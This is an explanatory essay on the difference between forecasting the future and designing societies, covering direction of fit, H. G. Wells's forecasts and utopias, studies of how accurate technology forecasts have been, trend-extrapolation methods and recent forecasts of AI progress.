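# Predictive and prescriptive futurism: forecasting technology and designing societies

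## What is the difference between predicting a future and prescribing one?

Predictive futurism is the attempt to work out what the future will be like, and prescriptive futurism what it should be like. A demographer who estimates the population of Lagos in 2080 is predicting, while an architect who draws up an ideal city is prescribing. Many well-known books about the future do both, sometimes on the same page, and the switch is easy to miss because the English word "will" can express either an expectation or a resolve. The basic unit of predictive work is the *forecast*, a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date, a probability and a way to tell whether it came true. The basic unit of prescriptive work is the *design*, a proposal for how a whole society, city or economy should be organised.

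The sentence "By 2050 cities will have no private cars" can be a prediction or a prescription. A transport analyst might write it as a forecast after years of studying licence numbers and car sales. If private cars still fill the streets of Lyon and Osaka in 2050, the analyst was wrong. A city planner might write the same sentence at the head of a plan. If the cars are still there in 2050, the cities have not carried out the plan, but the planner can still defend it. A critic of the plan needs a different objection, perhaps that a city without cars would strand disabled residents or that the money would do more good in hospitals. These objections don't count against the forecast, since a bad outcome can still be the likely one. But both the forecast and the plan are open to the objection that no electorate would ever vote for a ban. If that is true, the analyst has probably misjudged the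 odds, and the planner has proposed something that nobody can bring about.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers describe this contrast as a difference in *direction of fit*. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* gives predictions the same "word-to-world" fit as the detective's record, meaning that the words have to match how things are. Commands have the "world-to-word" fit of the shopping list, and so do designs. A mismatch with the world therefore makes a forecast wrong, but not necessarily a design.

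Wording alone does not show whether a speaker is predicting a future or prescribing one. *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which may be a prediction, a command or a threat. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* uses "I am going to fail this exam", which most students would say in despair but someone could say as a plan. Anscombe distinguished the two by how the speaker justifies the sentence. Asked "Why?", someone estimating the future gives evidence, while someone expressing an intention gives a reason for acting. The transport analyst will point to young people who never learn to drive, and the planner to the need to protect children's lungs. This test works on almost any sentence about the future, even when the speaker has not noticed that they are both predicting and prescribing.

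A person can also intend one outcome and expect another. Anscombe considered cases where someone might say both "I am not going to", expressing an intention, and "I am going to", expressing a belief. A mayor can be wholly committed to a car-free city by 2050 and still put the chance of it at one in ten without contradiction.

Direction of fit, however, is too coarse to separate an assertion from a conjecture. Both have to match the world, but "How do you know?" is a fair reply only to the assertion. It isn't a fair reply to a *scenario*, a connected account of how events might unfold, because someone who writes a scenario in which robot taxis replace private cars has not yet claimed that this will happen.

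### Is and ought

The Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that it is far from obvious how to get from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Philosophers now use the name "Hume's law" for the thesis that no ethical conclusion follows from purely factual premises. The same applies to statements about what *will be*. If private cars are going to vanish from cities, that alone is no reason to welcome or hasten the change. The opposite mistake is wishful thinking, such as treating the merits of a car-free city as evidence that it is coming.

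An argument for the planner's position needs at least these steps:

1. If cities remove private cars, fewer people will die on the roads and the air will be cleaner.
2. Those gains matter more than the convenience that drivers lose.
3. So cities ought to remove private cars.

Line 1 is a *conditional forecast*, a claim about what will happen if people take some action or some condition holds. Hume's point is only that the conclusion does not follow without line 2, however good the evidence for line 1. Writers often leave line 2 unstated because they think it is obvious, and sometimes it is.

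Some people think evidence can bear on values. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006), a survey of how researchers classify studies of the future, describes an approach set out by the futures scholar Wendell Bell, which aims to find what is objectively good by evaluating possible futures against objective facts. If that can be done, line 2 is also partly a matter for research. It would be different research, though, because showing that a future is good would still take an argument beyond showing that it is likely.

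### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has an event, a date, a probability and a set of conditions. In symbols:

P(E by t | C) = p

This means that the probability of event E happening by time t, given conditions C, is p. The sentence about cars supplies little more than a date. It doesn't specify whether "cities" means every city or most large ones, or whether a leased car counts as private. A usable version, which other people could check, might be: "By 31 December 2050, at least ten of the world's fifty most populous cities will prohibit residents from keeping a privately owned car within the city limits; probability 4 per cent, assuming no world war."

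Each part removes a way for the author to avoid being proved wrong. A forecast with no date can never fail, because its author can always ask for more time. Without a definition of the event, the author can decide afterwards what counted. A forecaster who gives probabilities can be judged fairly only over many forecasts, because events rated at 70 per cent should fail to happen about three times in ten and a single miss proves little. If the conditions do not hold, the forecast is void and nobody learns whether it was right.

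A *projection* is the result a model gives under stated assumptions. Unlike a forecast, it does not include a claim that the assumptions will hold. For example, a traffic model might show private cars disappearing by 2050 if fuel prices triple. This becomes a prediction about 2050 only if the model's builders also say how likely prices are to triple.

### The parts of a design

A design for a society is more complicated than a prediction. It includes a ranking of values, a proposed way to organize society, a forecast that this would achieve what is valued if adopted, and a plan for getting there from the present.

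| Part | In the car-free city | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of values | Safety, clean air and street space matter more than door-to-door convenience | An argument about what matters, which measurements can inform but not settle |
| Arrangement | No private cars inside the city limits; trams, taxis and delivery permits instead | Vagueness, or a clash between parts, such as a ban that leaves night workers with no way home |
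| Conditional forecast | With the ban and the trams in place, injuries and pollution fall and people still get to work | Districts or cities that tried it and got another result |
| Path | New tram lines by 2035, no new car permits after 2040, last permits lapse in 2050 | A step that voters, courts or budgets would block |

The bottom two rows are forecasts, and researchers can test them like any others. A design also contains predictions, as well as a statement of what someone wants. Anscombe's analysis of acting for a purpose shows why. A person who does one thing in order that another should happen must treat the remark "but if you do that, it won't happen" as incompatible with the intention. A planner who proposes a ban in order to reduce road deaths, and then agrees that it will not reduce them, has given up the proposal. The nearest thing to an exception is a design whose author values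 the arrangement for itself, such as someone who holds that private cars are an unjust use of public land whatever the accident figures show. Even then, planning how to reach that arrangement involves many predictions.

The conditional forecast is usually comparative as well. If G is the good result, A the proposed arrangement and B the best alternative, then recommending A for the sake of G normally requires P(G | A) to be greater than P(G | B). Showing that A would do some good is not enough if B would do the same good with fewer drawbacks. Advocates of ideal societies have often made the easier comparison, between their design and the present at its worst.

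Better evidence about a policy's effects does not settle how to rank values. Suppose two councillors trust the same traffic study, which estimates that the ban would prevent 40 deaths a year and add nine minutes to the average commute. One votes for the ban and the other against it. More traffic data won't resolve their dispute, because they disagree about whether preventing those deaths justifies the longer commute. If they disagreed instead about whether the ban would prevent 40 deaths or four, a better study might resolve it. Public arguments about designs tend to confuse these two kinds of disagreement, which helps whoever has the weaker evidence.

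Planners often construct the path by *backcasting*, which means starting from a chosen future and working back to the steps that would lead there. In the car-free city, the last permits lapse in 2050, so the city must stop issuing them around 2040, which means the trams must be running by 2035. These dates are deadlines, and the backcast doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to meet them. If one assigns a probability to each step, the chance of completing the whole path is usually low. For example, if a path has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of completing all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. A design is *feasible* if people could bring it about and then keep it going, and judging that takes more than a list of steps.

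### How futures researchers sort their own work

Professional futurists have drawn similar lines for more than half a century, though not always in the same place. In a 1967 report for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich industrial countries, Erich Jantsch separated *exploratory* forecasting, which works forward from present knowledge, from *normative* forecasting, which starts with future goals and works back to the technologies that would serve them. The distinction was soon well enough established for an MIT paper, *Exploratory and normative technological forecasting* (Roberts, 1969), to appraise it critically. "Normative forecasting" is an unfortunate name, because someone who starts with a goal and asks which inventions would reach it is working out part of a design, and the only forecasts involved are conditional ones about whether the inventions would work.

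Futures researchers were mixing prediction and prescription before they used those terms. Kristóf (2024), in *Development tendencies and turning points of futures studies*, counts the American policy scientist Harold Lasswell among the field's founders. Lasswell examined what was possible and probable if current policies continued, then argued for other policies to reach a future that society wanted. According to Kristóf, the field mainly aimed to make scientific predictions in the 1950s and 1960s, and discussion of preferred futures became prominent in the 1970s. Early dissenters included the French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel, who insisted that nobody can know the future, only conjecture about it, and that futures work was therefore an art. In Eastern Europe, long-term forecasting was part of central economic planning, so the state's forecasts differed little from its plans.

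In 1981, Roy Amara divided futures into *possible*, *probable* and *preferable*, and this division became a common starting point. Börjeson and colleagues adapted it by asking whether the user of a study needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a specific target. They also report a parallel scheme by Karl Dreborg, who matched forecasting with predictive thinking, external scenarios (accounts of developments outside the user's control) with thinking about eventualities, and backcasting with visionary thinking.

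These schemes have three categories, while the distinction between forecasts and designs has only two. The extra category, for what *can* happen, contains claims that are true or false depending on the facts, as forecasts are, but that commit their authors to less. This category is useful, but it also lets an author whose vivid scenario fails to come true reply that it was only a possibility. Börjeson and colleagues add that one study can contain several types, so it is safer to classify individual claims than whole books.

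The design historian Victor Margolin drew the line in terms closer to those used here. Margolin (2007), in *Design, the Future and the Human Spirit*, distinguished predictive scenarios, whose authors gather data and look for patterns in events too complex to control by fiat, from prescriptive scenarios, which set out a strong vision of what should happen. In prescriptive scenarios, Margolin wrote, data "plays a subordinate role in the argument for a specific course of action". Margolin put technological forecasting mainly on the predictive side. (Confusingly, Margolin defined a predictive scenario as one about what *could* happen, which Börjeson and colleagues would file under a different question.)

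The remark about data fairly describes much visionary writing, and it is right about the ranking of values. But it would be a bad rule for how to argue, because the conditional forecast inside a design needs data as much as any other forecast does. Margolin's own example of practical success shows this. Jaime Lerner, an architect who first became mayor of the Brazilian city of Curitiba in 1971, carried out hundreds of projects there, including a bus system that made public transport more efficient. Margolin doubted that countries with different political cultures could easily repeat what Lerner did. This is a doubt about a conditional forecast, and the way to resolve it is to look at other cities that tried.

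Predictive work can serve prescriptive ends and remain distinct from prescription. Margolin quotes Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, whose study *The Year 2000* appeared in 1967, as saying that the purpose of anticipating events is to "make the desirable more likely and the undesirable less likely". A flood forecast has the same purpose. The boundary is less clear in what governments and companies now call *foresight*. Shala (2018), in *Foresight and Social Epistemology*, reports that the foresight researcher Kerstin Cuhls distinguishes foresight from forecasting by its emphasis on debate, consensus and commitment, among other things. People need commitment from their audience when they mean to bring something about, but not when they only forecast it.

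### H. G. Wells as forecaster and designer

Between 1901 and 1905 the English novelist H. G. Wells wrote a forecast, a defence of forecasting, a design for a society, and an argument that designing societies is the proper business of social science. He started with the forecast, *Anticipations* (Wells, 1902), which began as a magazine serial in 1901. It promised a "sincerely intended forecast" of the new century. Wells chose not to write it as fiction because, he argued, earlier writers had found the chance to be satirical too tempting.

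The opening chapter, on transport, has most of what a forecast should have. Wells expected motor trucks, motor omnibuses and private motor carriages that could cover three hundred miles or more in a day. Because slow horse traffic would hamper the omnibus companies competing with suburban railways, they would build roads for motors alone, with opposing traffic kept apart and bridges where routes crossed. This might begin within the decade, and the magazines of 1910 would report thousands of miles of such roads in America and Germany. Wells made the forecast conditional on the railways staying hostile and admitted that it was perhaps rash. He expressed his confidence in phrases, from "conceivably" up to "absolutely convinced", rather than in probabilities.

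Yet Wells had a preference before he started forecasting. He first described the ideal conveyance, one that could go swiftly to any point a traveller chose, and scolded the railway builders for missing it when they copied the width of a horse cart. He then returned to this ideal and asked what hopes there were of attaining it. The competition between omnibuses and railways, unlike the ideal, is evidence that the special roads would come, though the ideal probably suggested to Wells where to look.

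By the last chapter, Wells is mainly describing the future he prefers. The chapter is about the New Republic, a future world state of "capable rational men", and in the 1901 serial Wells wrote that the earlier chapters had mainly served to show that such a republic was an attainable possibility. The word "attainable" suggests a plan. The serial headed this chapter "The Faith, Morals, and Public Policy of the New Republic", while the contents page of the 1902 book has "Faith, Morals, and Public Policy in the Twentieth Century", as if the two titles were interchangeable. Wells still uses the future tense throughout, writing that the men of the New Republic will be religious, believe in free will and remake ethics. But the answers to Anscombe's question "Why?" are now largely reasons for approving of these men.

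Wells also used the chapter to argue for eugenics, the selective breeding of human beings. He declared whole masses of humanity inferior in their claim upon the future and wrote that to give them equality would be to sink to their level. His step from fact to value is unusually explicit. He took natural selection as the fact and argued that if the universe looks unethical by present standards, "we must reconsider these standards and reconstruct our ethics". He justified this step by declaring his faith that the general purpose of things is right. A reader who lacks that faith can accept everything Darwin wrote about selection and still reject all of Wells's policy.

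Wells defended forecasting in a 1902 lecture at the Royal Institution in London, later printed as *The Discovery of the Future* (Wells, 1913). The lecture argued by analogy with geology. Nobody remembers the age of the pterodactyls, but scientists reconstructed it by asking what had caused the rocks and bones that exist now. They might work forward in the same way by asking what present causes will produce. To the objection that human beings are too unpredictable, Wells replied that nobody can foretell where a single grain from a cartload of sand will land, but anyone can foretell the shape of the heap. Wells recognised that this comparison is weak because an exceptional person can move other people as no grain of sand can move other grains. If such people matter as much as they seem to, then the most anyone can offer is "a conditional sort of prophecy", of the form that if people do this,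 that will follow. But Wells denied that they matter so much, and thought history would have run on much the same if Napoleon and Julius Caesar had been swapped at birth with other famous men.

That is a large assumption to base on an analogy with a heap of sand, and Wells made another in the lecture. He conceded that science could not rule out the destruction of humanity by a body from space or a pestilence, but he left such events out of his forecast by what he openly called an act of faith. A forecaster may have good grounds for rating a catastrophe as improbable, but the fact that it would make life pointless is not one of them.

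*A Modern Utopia* followed in 1905. It is set on an imaginary twin of the Earth, where a voluntary order of guardians, the samurai, administers a world state. The book makes no dated predictions, so the passage of time cannot refute it. Wells had predicted a world state in *Anticipations*, but here he could recommend one without claiming that it was coming. His opinions had also changed between the two books. *Pragmatic Utopianism and Race* (Bell, 2017) describes Wells's attack on the race theories of the day, drawing heavily on *A Modern Utopia*, and notes a marked shift in his views on eugenics.

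Wells (1905) made the general case for such books in an essay of the same year, *The So-called Science of Sociology*. He argued that counting and classifying work well on atoms, which are numberless, but less well as the things under study become fewer and larger. Sociology has a single specimen, humanity, and nothing to compare it with, so it cannot be an exact science. This is hard to reconcile with his cartload of sand argument of 1902, in which the large number of human beings made society predictable. Wells concluded that the distinctive method of sociology should be to create utopias and criticise them exhaustively. Sociologists would compare existing institutions with those of an ideal state, and would use what they knew of collective psychology to judge whether the ideal was practicable. The criticism makes this a method, because it tests the forecasts inside a utopia against some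 evidence.

Bell records that few social scientists took up the programme. The sociologist Ruth Levitas later defended it in *Back to the Future* (Levitas, 2010), arguing that Wells was substantially right. She wrote that sociologists had suppressed utopias and value judgements for a century, and would have a wider range of social alternatives to offer if they allowed both again.

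## How are technology forecasts checked, and how accurate have they been?

Checking a technology forecast means comparing it with what happened once its date has passed, but forecasters often leave room for argument about whether they were right. H. G. Wells, for example, forecast thousands of miles of motor-only roads in America and Germany by 1910. Both countries built networks of such roads, but decades later. Wells didn't say how to score a forecast that came true late, so a judge could either credit him with foreseeing the motorway or mark the forecast wrong because it missed its date.

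A *resolution rule* sets out in advance what will count as a forecast coming true and where judges will look to find out. If forecasters don't write one, whoever checks the forecast has to invent one afterwards. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, did this for 435 forecasts from reports that governments, international bodies and research institutes published between 1964 and 2000. An event counted as on time if it missed the forecast date by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Small differences in wording changed the verdict. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 was right, because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 was wrong. A 1964 study by RAND, an American research institute, forecast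 that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka, which fits that description, dates from 1942, so Mullins's researchers supposed that they had misread the forecast.

Forecasts also need to be compared with a baseline, because a prediction can be accurate without being informative. A yearly prediction that computers will get cheaper will nearly always be right, but nobody will learn anything from it. Common baselines are that nothing changes, that the present trend continues, or that an event happens as often as similar events have in the past. Mullins used random guessing as the baseline and calculated that it would have succeeded about 21 per cent of the time.

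### Scoring probabilities

Probabilities allow a finer score than right or wrong. The usual one is the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no event it is commonly written as:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster stated, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always saying 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by saying 0.5 each time.

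Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so stating a probability above or below q makes the expected score worse.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be useless. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days. A forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and averages a Brier score of 0.21. A colleague says 80 per cent on some mornings and 10 per cent on the others, and it rains on 80 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. The colleague is equally well calibrated but averages a better score,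 0.11, because these forecasts separate the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't. People can use them to decide when to carry an umbrella.

### Why detail makes a scenario less likely

Scenarios are harder to score because they combine many claims, whose probabilities multiply as they do for the steps of a plan. A scenario with ten independent steps, each 90 per cent likely, has only about a 35 per cent chance of coming true in full, so its author can be right to feel confident about each step even though the scenario is probably wrong somewhere. If each success makes the next more likely, the chance is higher, but it can never exceed the probability of the least likely step.

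Readers tend to find a detailed forecast more likely, because detail makes a story easier to picture. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 with professional forecasters at a conference. They asked some of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, even though a suspension for any reason is at least as likely as one that follows an invasion.

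Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener acknowledged in *The Year 2000* (1967), the best-known work of post-war futurism, that a projection without surprises might have less than one chance in a hundred of coming true and still be more probable than any of 999 alternatives (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). Grading a scenario as a single forecast is therefore unfair, because it will almost always fail. A judge can grade each step separately, but then the author gets credit for the easy steps and may still have missed the claim that mattered.

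### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

*The Year 2000* also listed one hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities independently rate these forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". The experts judged about 45 per cent of them successful. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

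About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication came true, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright argues that this was because the costs of the underlying components were already falling steadily in 1967 and kept falling, which made one new application after another affordable. No comparable trend supported the forecast of hibernation.

Whether 45 per cent is a good result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser considered a more charitable reading, that they meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance, but found evidence against it on a nearby page, which lists 25 "less likely" innovations at odds as high as five to one in favour. Anything more likely than that has a probability above 83 per cent. If they had assigned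 a probability of 0.9 to each of the hundred innovations and 45 came true, their average Brier score would have been 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by assigning 0.5 to each. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident, but noted that many of the forecasts were ambiguous and that nobody had polled other experts in 1967 to provide a baseline.

### Larger samples

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) coded about 300 forecasts for nine attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon were associated with accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. The events that experts forecast were the most likely to happen eventually, but trend lines predicted the timing better. Wells's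 forecast of motor roads fits that pattern. Mistimed events were about as likely to arrive early as late. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, and the data did not show why.

The same group then enlarged the sample to 1,055 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that six of eight methods beat a random guess, but that the researchers could not use any combination of attributes to predict which forecasts would succeed.

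Mullins, a member of that group, followed up in 2018 with the long-range forecasts described above, all of them made at least ten years ahead and some about populations or economies instead of technology. Setting aside methods with very few cases, the success rates were:

| Method | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 38 of 78 | 49% |
| Extending a trend in words | 15 of 36 | 42% |
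| Models | 41 of 107 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 128 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 58 | 17% |
| Random guess (calculated) | | 21% |

Mullins concluded that every method beats guessing, but this misreads the test for expert opinion. The test checked only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing. Expert opinion was not significantly worse, but its actual success rate was still lower than that of guessing. This is weak evidence about experts in general, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, the 1964 RAND study.

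Mullins found no further decline in the success rate beyond ten years. Forecasts made more than twenty years ahead succeeded about as often as those made for ten. This may be due to the scoring rule, whose 30 per cent margin allows a ten-year forecast to be off by three years either way and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Under that rule, the success rate would stay constant if timing errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon.

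These figures also leave out the forecasts that nobody could check. Mullins could verify only 57 per cent of the forecasts that were specific enough to assess, and Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had chosen the documents partly for their analytical rigour. Forecasts in general are probably worse. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of American predictions from that period had come true or were on their way to doing so, and that specialists did no better in their own fields than anyone else.

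Accuracy scores also depend on who does the grading. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and later graded them himself. According to the futurist Andy Hines's blog Hinesight, Kurzweil claimed that 78 per cent were exactly right and only 3 per cent wrong. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, had volunteers grade the same set. They called the predictions true or weakly true in 42 per cent of their 531 verdicts, and false or weakly false in 43 per cent. When Armstrong repeated this for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, only about a quarter of verdicts were favourable and about two-thirds were unfavourable. Kurzweil may have graded in good faith, since authors naturally read their own sentences as they meant them. But a rule written in 1999 for judging whether each prediction had come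 true would have left much less to interpretation.

### Extending a trend

Since numerical trends have the best record, it is worth seeing how such forecasts work. Two formulas dominate. *Moore's law* began as Gordon Moore's prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. (Whether chipmakers made it come true by treating it as a target is a separate matter.) In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

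cost at time t = (cost at the start) × e^(μt)

The rate μ is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, ties cost to experience instead of time:

cost = a × x^(−b)

Here x is the total number of units ever made, and a and b are constants for each technology. If b is 0.32, every doubling of x cuts the cost by about 20 per cent.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these and four rival formulas on the cost and production histories of 62 technologies. It used *hindcasting*, in which researchers fit a formula to the data available at some past date, forecast the years that followed and compare the forecast with what happened. Wright's law did best. Moore's law was "not far behind", according to an abstract quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), and errors grew steadily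 as forecasts reached further ahead. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and that when one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too.

The laws perform alike because production often grows exponentially. If x grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law implies that cost falls at the steady rate b × g, as in Moore's law. The choice between the laws hardly matters for forecasting, but a planner needs to know which is right because they imply different conditional forecasts. If people learn to make solar panels more cheaply by making them, a government that buys more panels will bring the price down sooner. If the price falls because research advances with time, buying more will change little. As long as production keeps growing steadily, even decades of accurate forecasts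 will not show which explanation is true.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far wrong such forecasts should go. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with a drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the cost moves by its usual rate μ plus a random shock n, and the shocks are permanent: after a lucky year, the next year starts from the lower cost. A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of the technology's normal year-to-year scatter, is then:

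(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made, and the τ²/m comes from misjudging the slope. The slope error compounds every year and becomes the larger term once the horizon is longer than the record used to make the forecast. If costs scatter by about 10 per cent from year to year and the forecaster has five yearly changes to work from, the typical error is about 17 per cent one year ahead, a factor of 2.2 at ten years and a factor of 4 at twenty. With thirty yearly changes, the ten-year error shrinks to a factor of about 1.5.

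Farmer and Lafond tested the theory by hindcasting the costs of 53 technologies. These included transistors, whose cost fell by roughly 40 per cent a year, and American milk, whose cost fell by about 2 per cent. Using five years of data for each forecast, they made more than 6,000 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. After they adjusted for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs, the errors for different technologies and horizons followed a single curve. Forecasters can use this curve to attach realistic probabilities to new forecasts. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

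Their sample makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, that showed no significant improvement over each technology's whole history. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known which ones to drop. They do report that the basic results hold when they vary the data they include. Extrapolation can also be too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison for six energy technologies in which both trend formulas and experts predicted slower falls in cost than actually occurred.

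### What AI can do

Forecasts about artificial intelligence could be checked unusually soon, and the early assessments conflict. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would pass 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, looking back after the release of ChatGPT, judged their estimates "just right" overall. But Piper and a co-author reviewed several kinds of evidence and concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised nearly everyone, including *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions).

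The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, brought both groups together in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about catastrophic risks and related developments over four months. The institute's 2025 follow-up compared their shorter-range forecasts with events. On average, superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the subject had given 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Treated as single forecasts, the two averages have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible. One miss is little evidence of poor calibration, but both groups had also given low probabilities to the scores that AI reached on three standard tests.

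In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared AI forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had been somewhat closer. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but still predicted that AI systems would solve only 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 per cent by September. Most forecasters also expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80 per cent reliability, by the end of the year, but it reached that level in April.

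The largest forecasting error was on original mathematics. In a survey of more than a thousand AI researchers in December 2024, the median answer was that AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI's AI agents solved one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof that they found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

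Company leaders, by contrast, were too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months, and calls this error small. An error of up to a factor of three is not small for someone planning a budget, but it is much smaller than the researchers' error on mathematics.

These misses are not fully independent. If one rate drives scores on mathematics, programming and long tasks, a forecaster who misjudges that rate will miss on all of them. Todd's forecasts went wrong in much this way. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the acceleration continued. The results are strong evidence that forecasters misjudged this period, but weaker evidence that they always underestimate AI.

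Some forecasters did get the pace right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to be able to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts on technical tests were mostly close, as the first rows of this table show:

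| Measure | Kind of claim | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Capability | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on repairing real software | Capability | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on hacking exercises | Capability | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Use | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | Social effect | 2% | about 0.6% |

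Group members who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later, which suggests that the group's general outlook does not explain its success.

### Use and social effect

The last two rows show that someone can forecast a technology well and still misjudge what people will do with it or think of it. Wise found that Americans between 1890 and 1940 predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves. The economist John Kay made a related point about Kahn and Wiener in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), observing that automated grocery stores were by then technically feasible, "but we don't want them". Post-war futurists also expected automation to bring a "leisure society". Machines did take over a great deal of work, but the forecast also depended on how people would use the gain. Rejeski and Olson,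 in *Has Futurism Failed?*, count this failed prophecy among the reasons that the field lost its standing.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's respondents underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Revenue also exceeded the projection in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Yet most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by then. An analyst at Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament had underestimated progress on technical tests but tended to overestimate economic indicators.

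Famous predictions about AI often mix these kinds of claim. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks the most prominent ones. By August 2026 it had settled five, of which four were wrong. The correct one was the Olympiad medal, which tested only capability. Three of the wrong ones were about work: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence cannot establish a success rate, but they are consistent with Todd's finding, since several came from company leaders who named too early a date.

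The gap between when people expect machines to be able to do a job and when they expect machines to be used for it can depend on how the question is worded. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, cite a survey in which researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap could reflect a belief that societies adopt technology slowly, but Sarma and colleagues also note that framing the same question differently can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. They add that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure anyone's calibration on such long-range questions.

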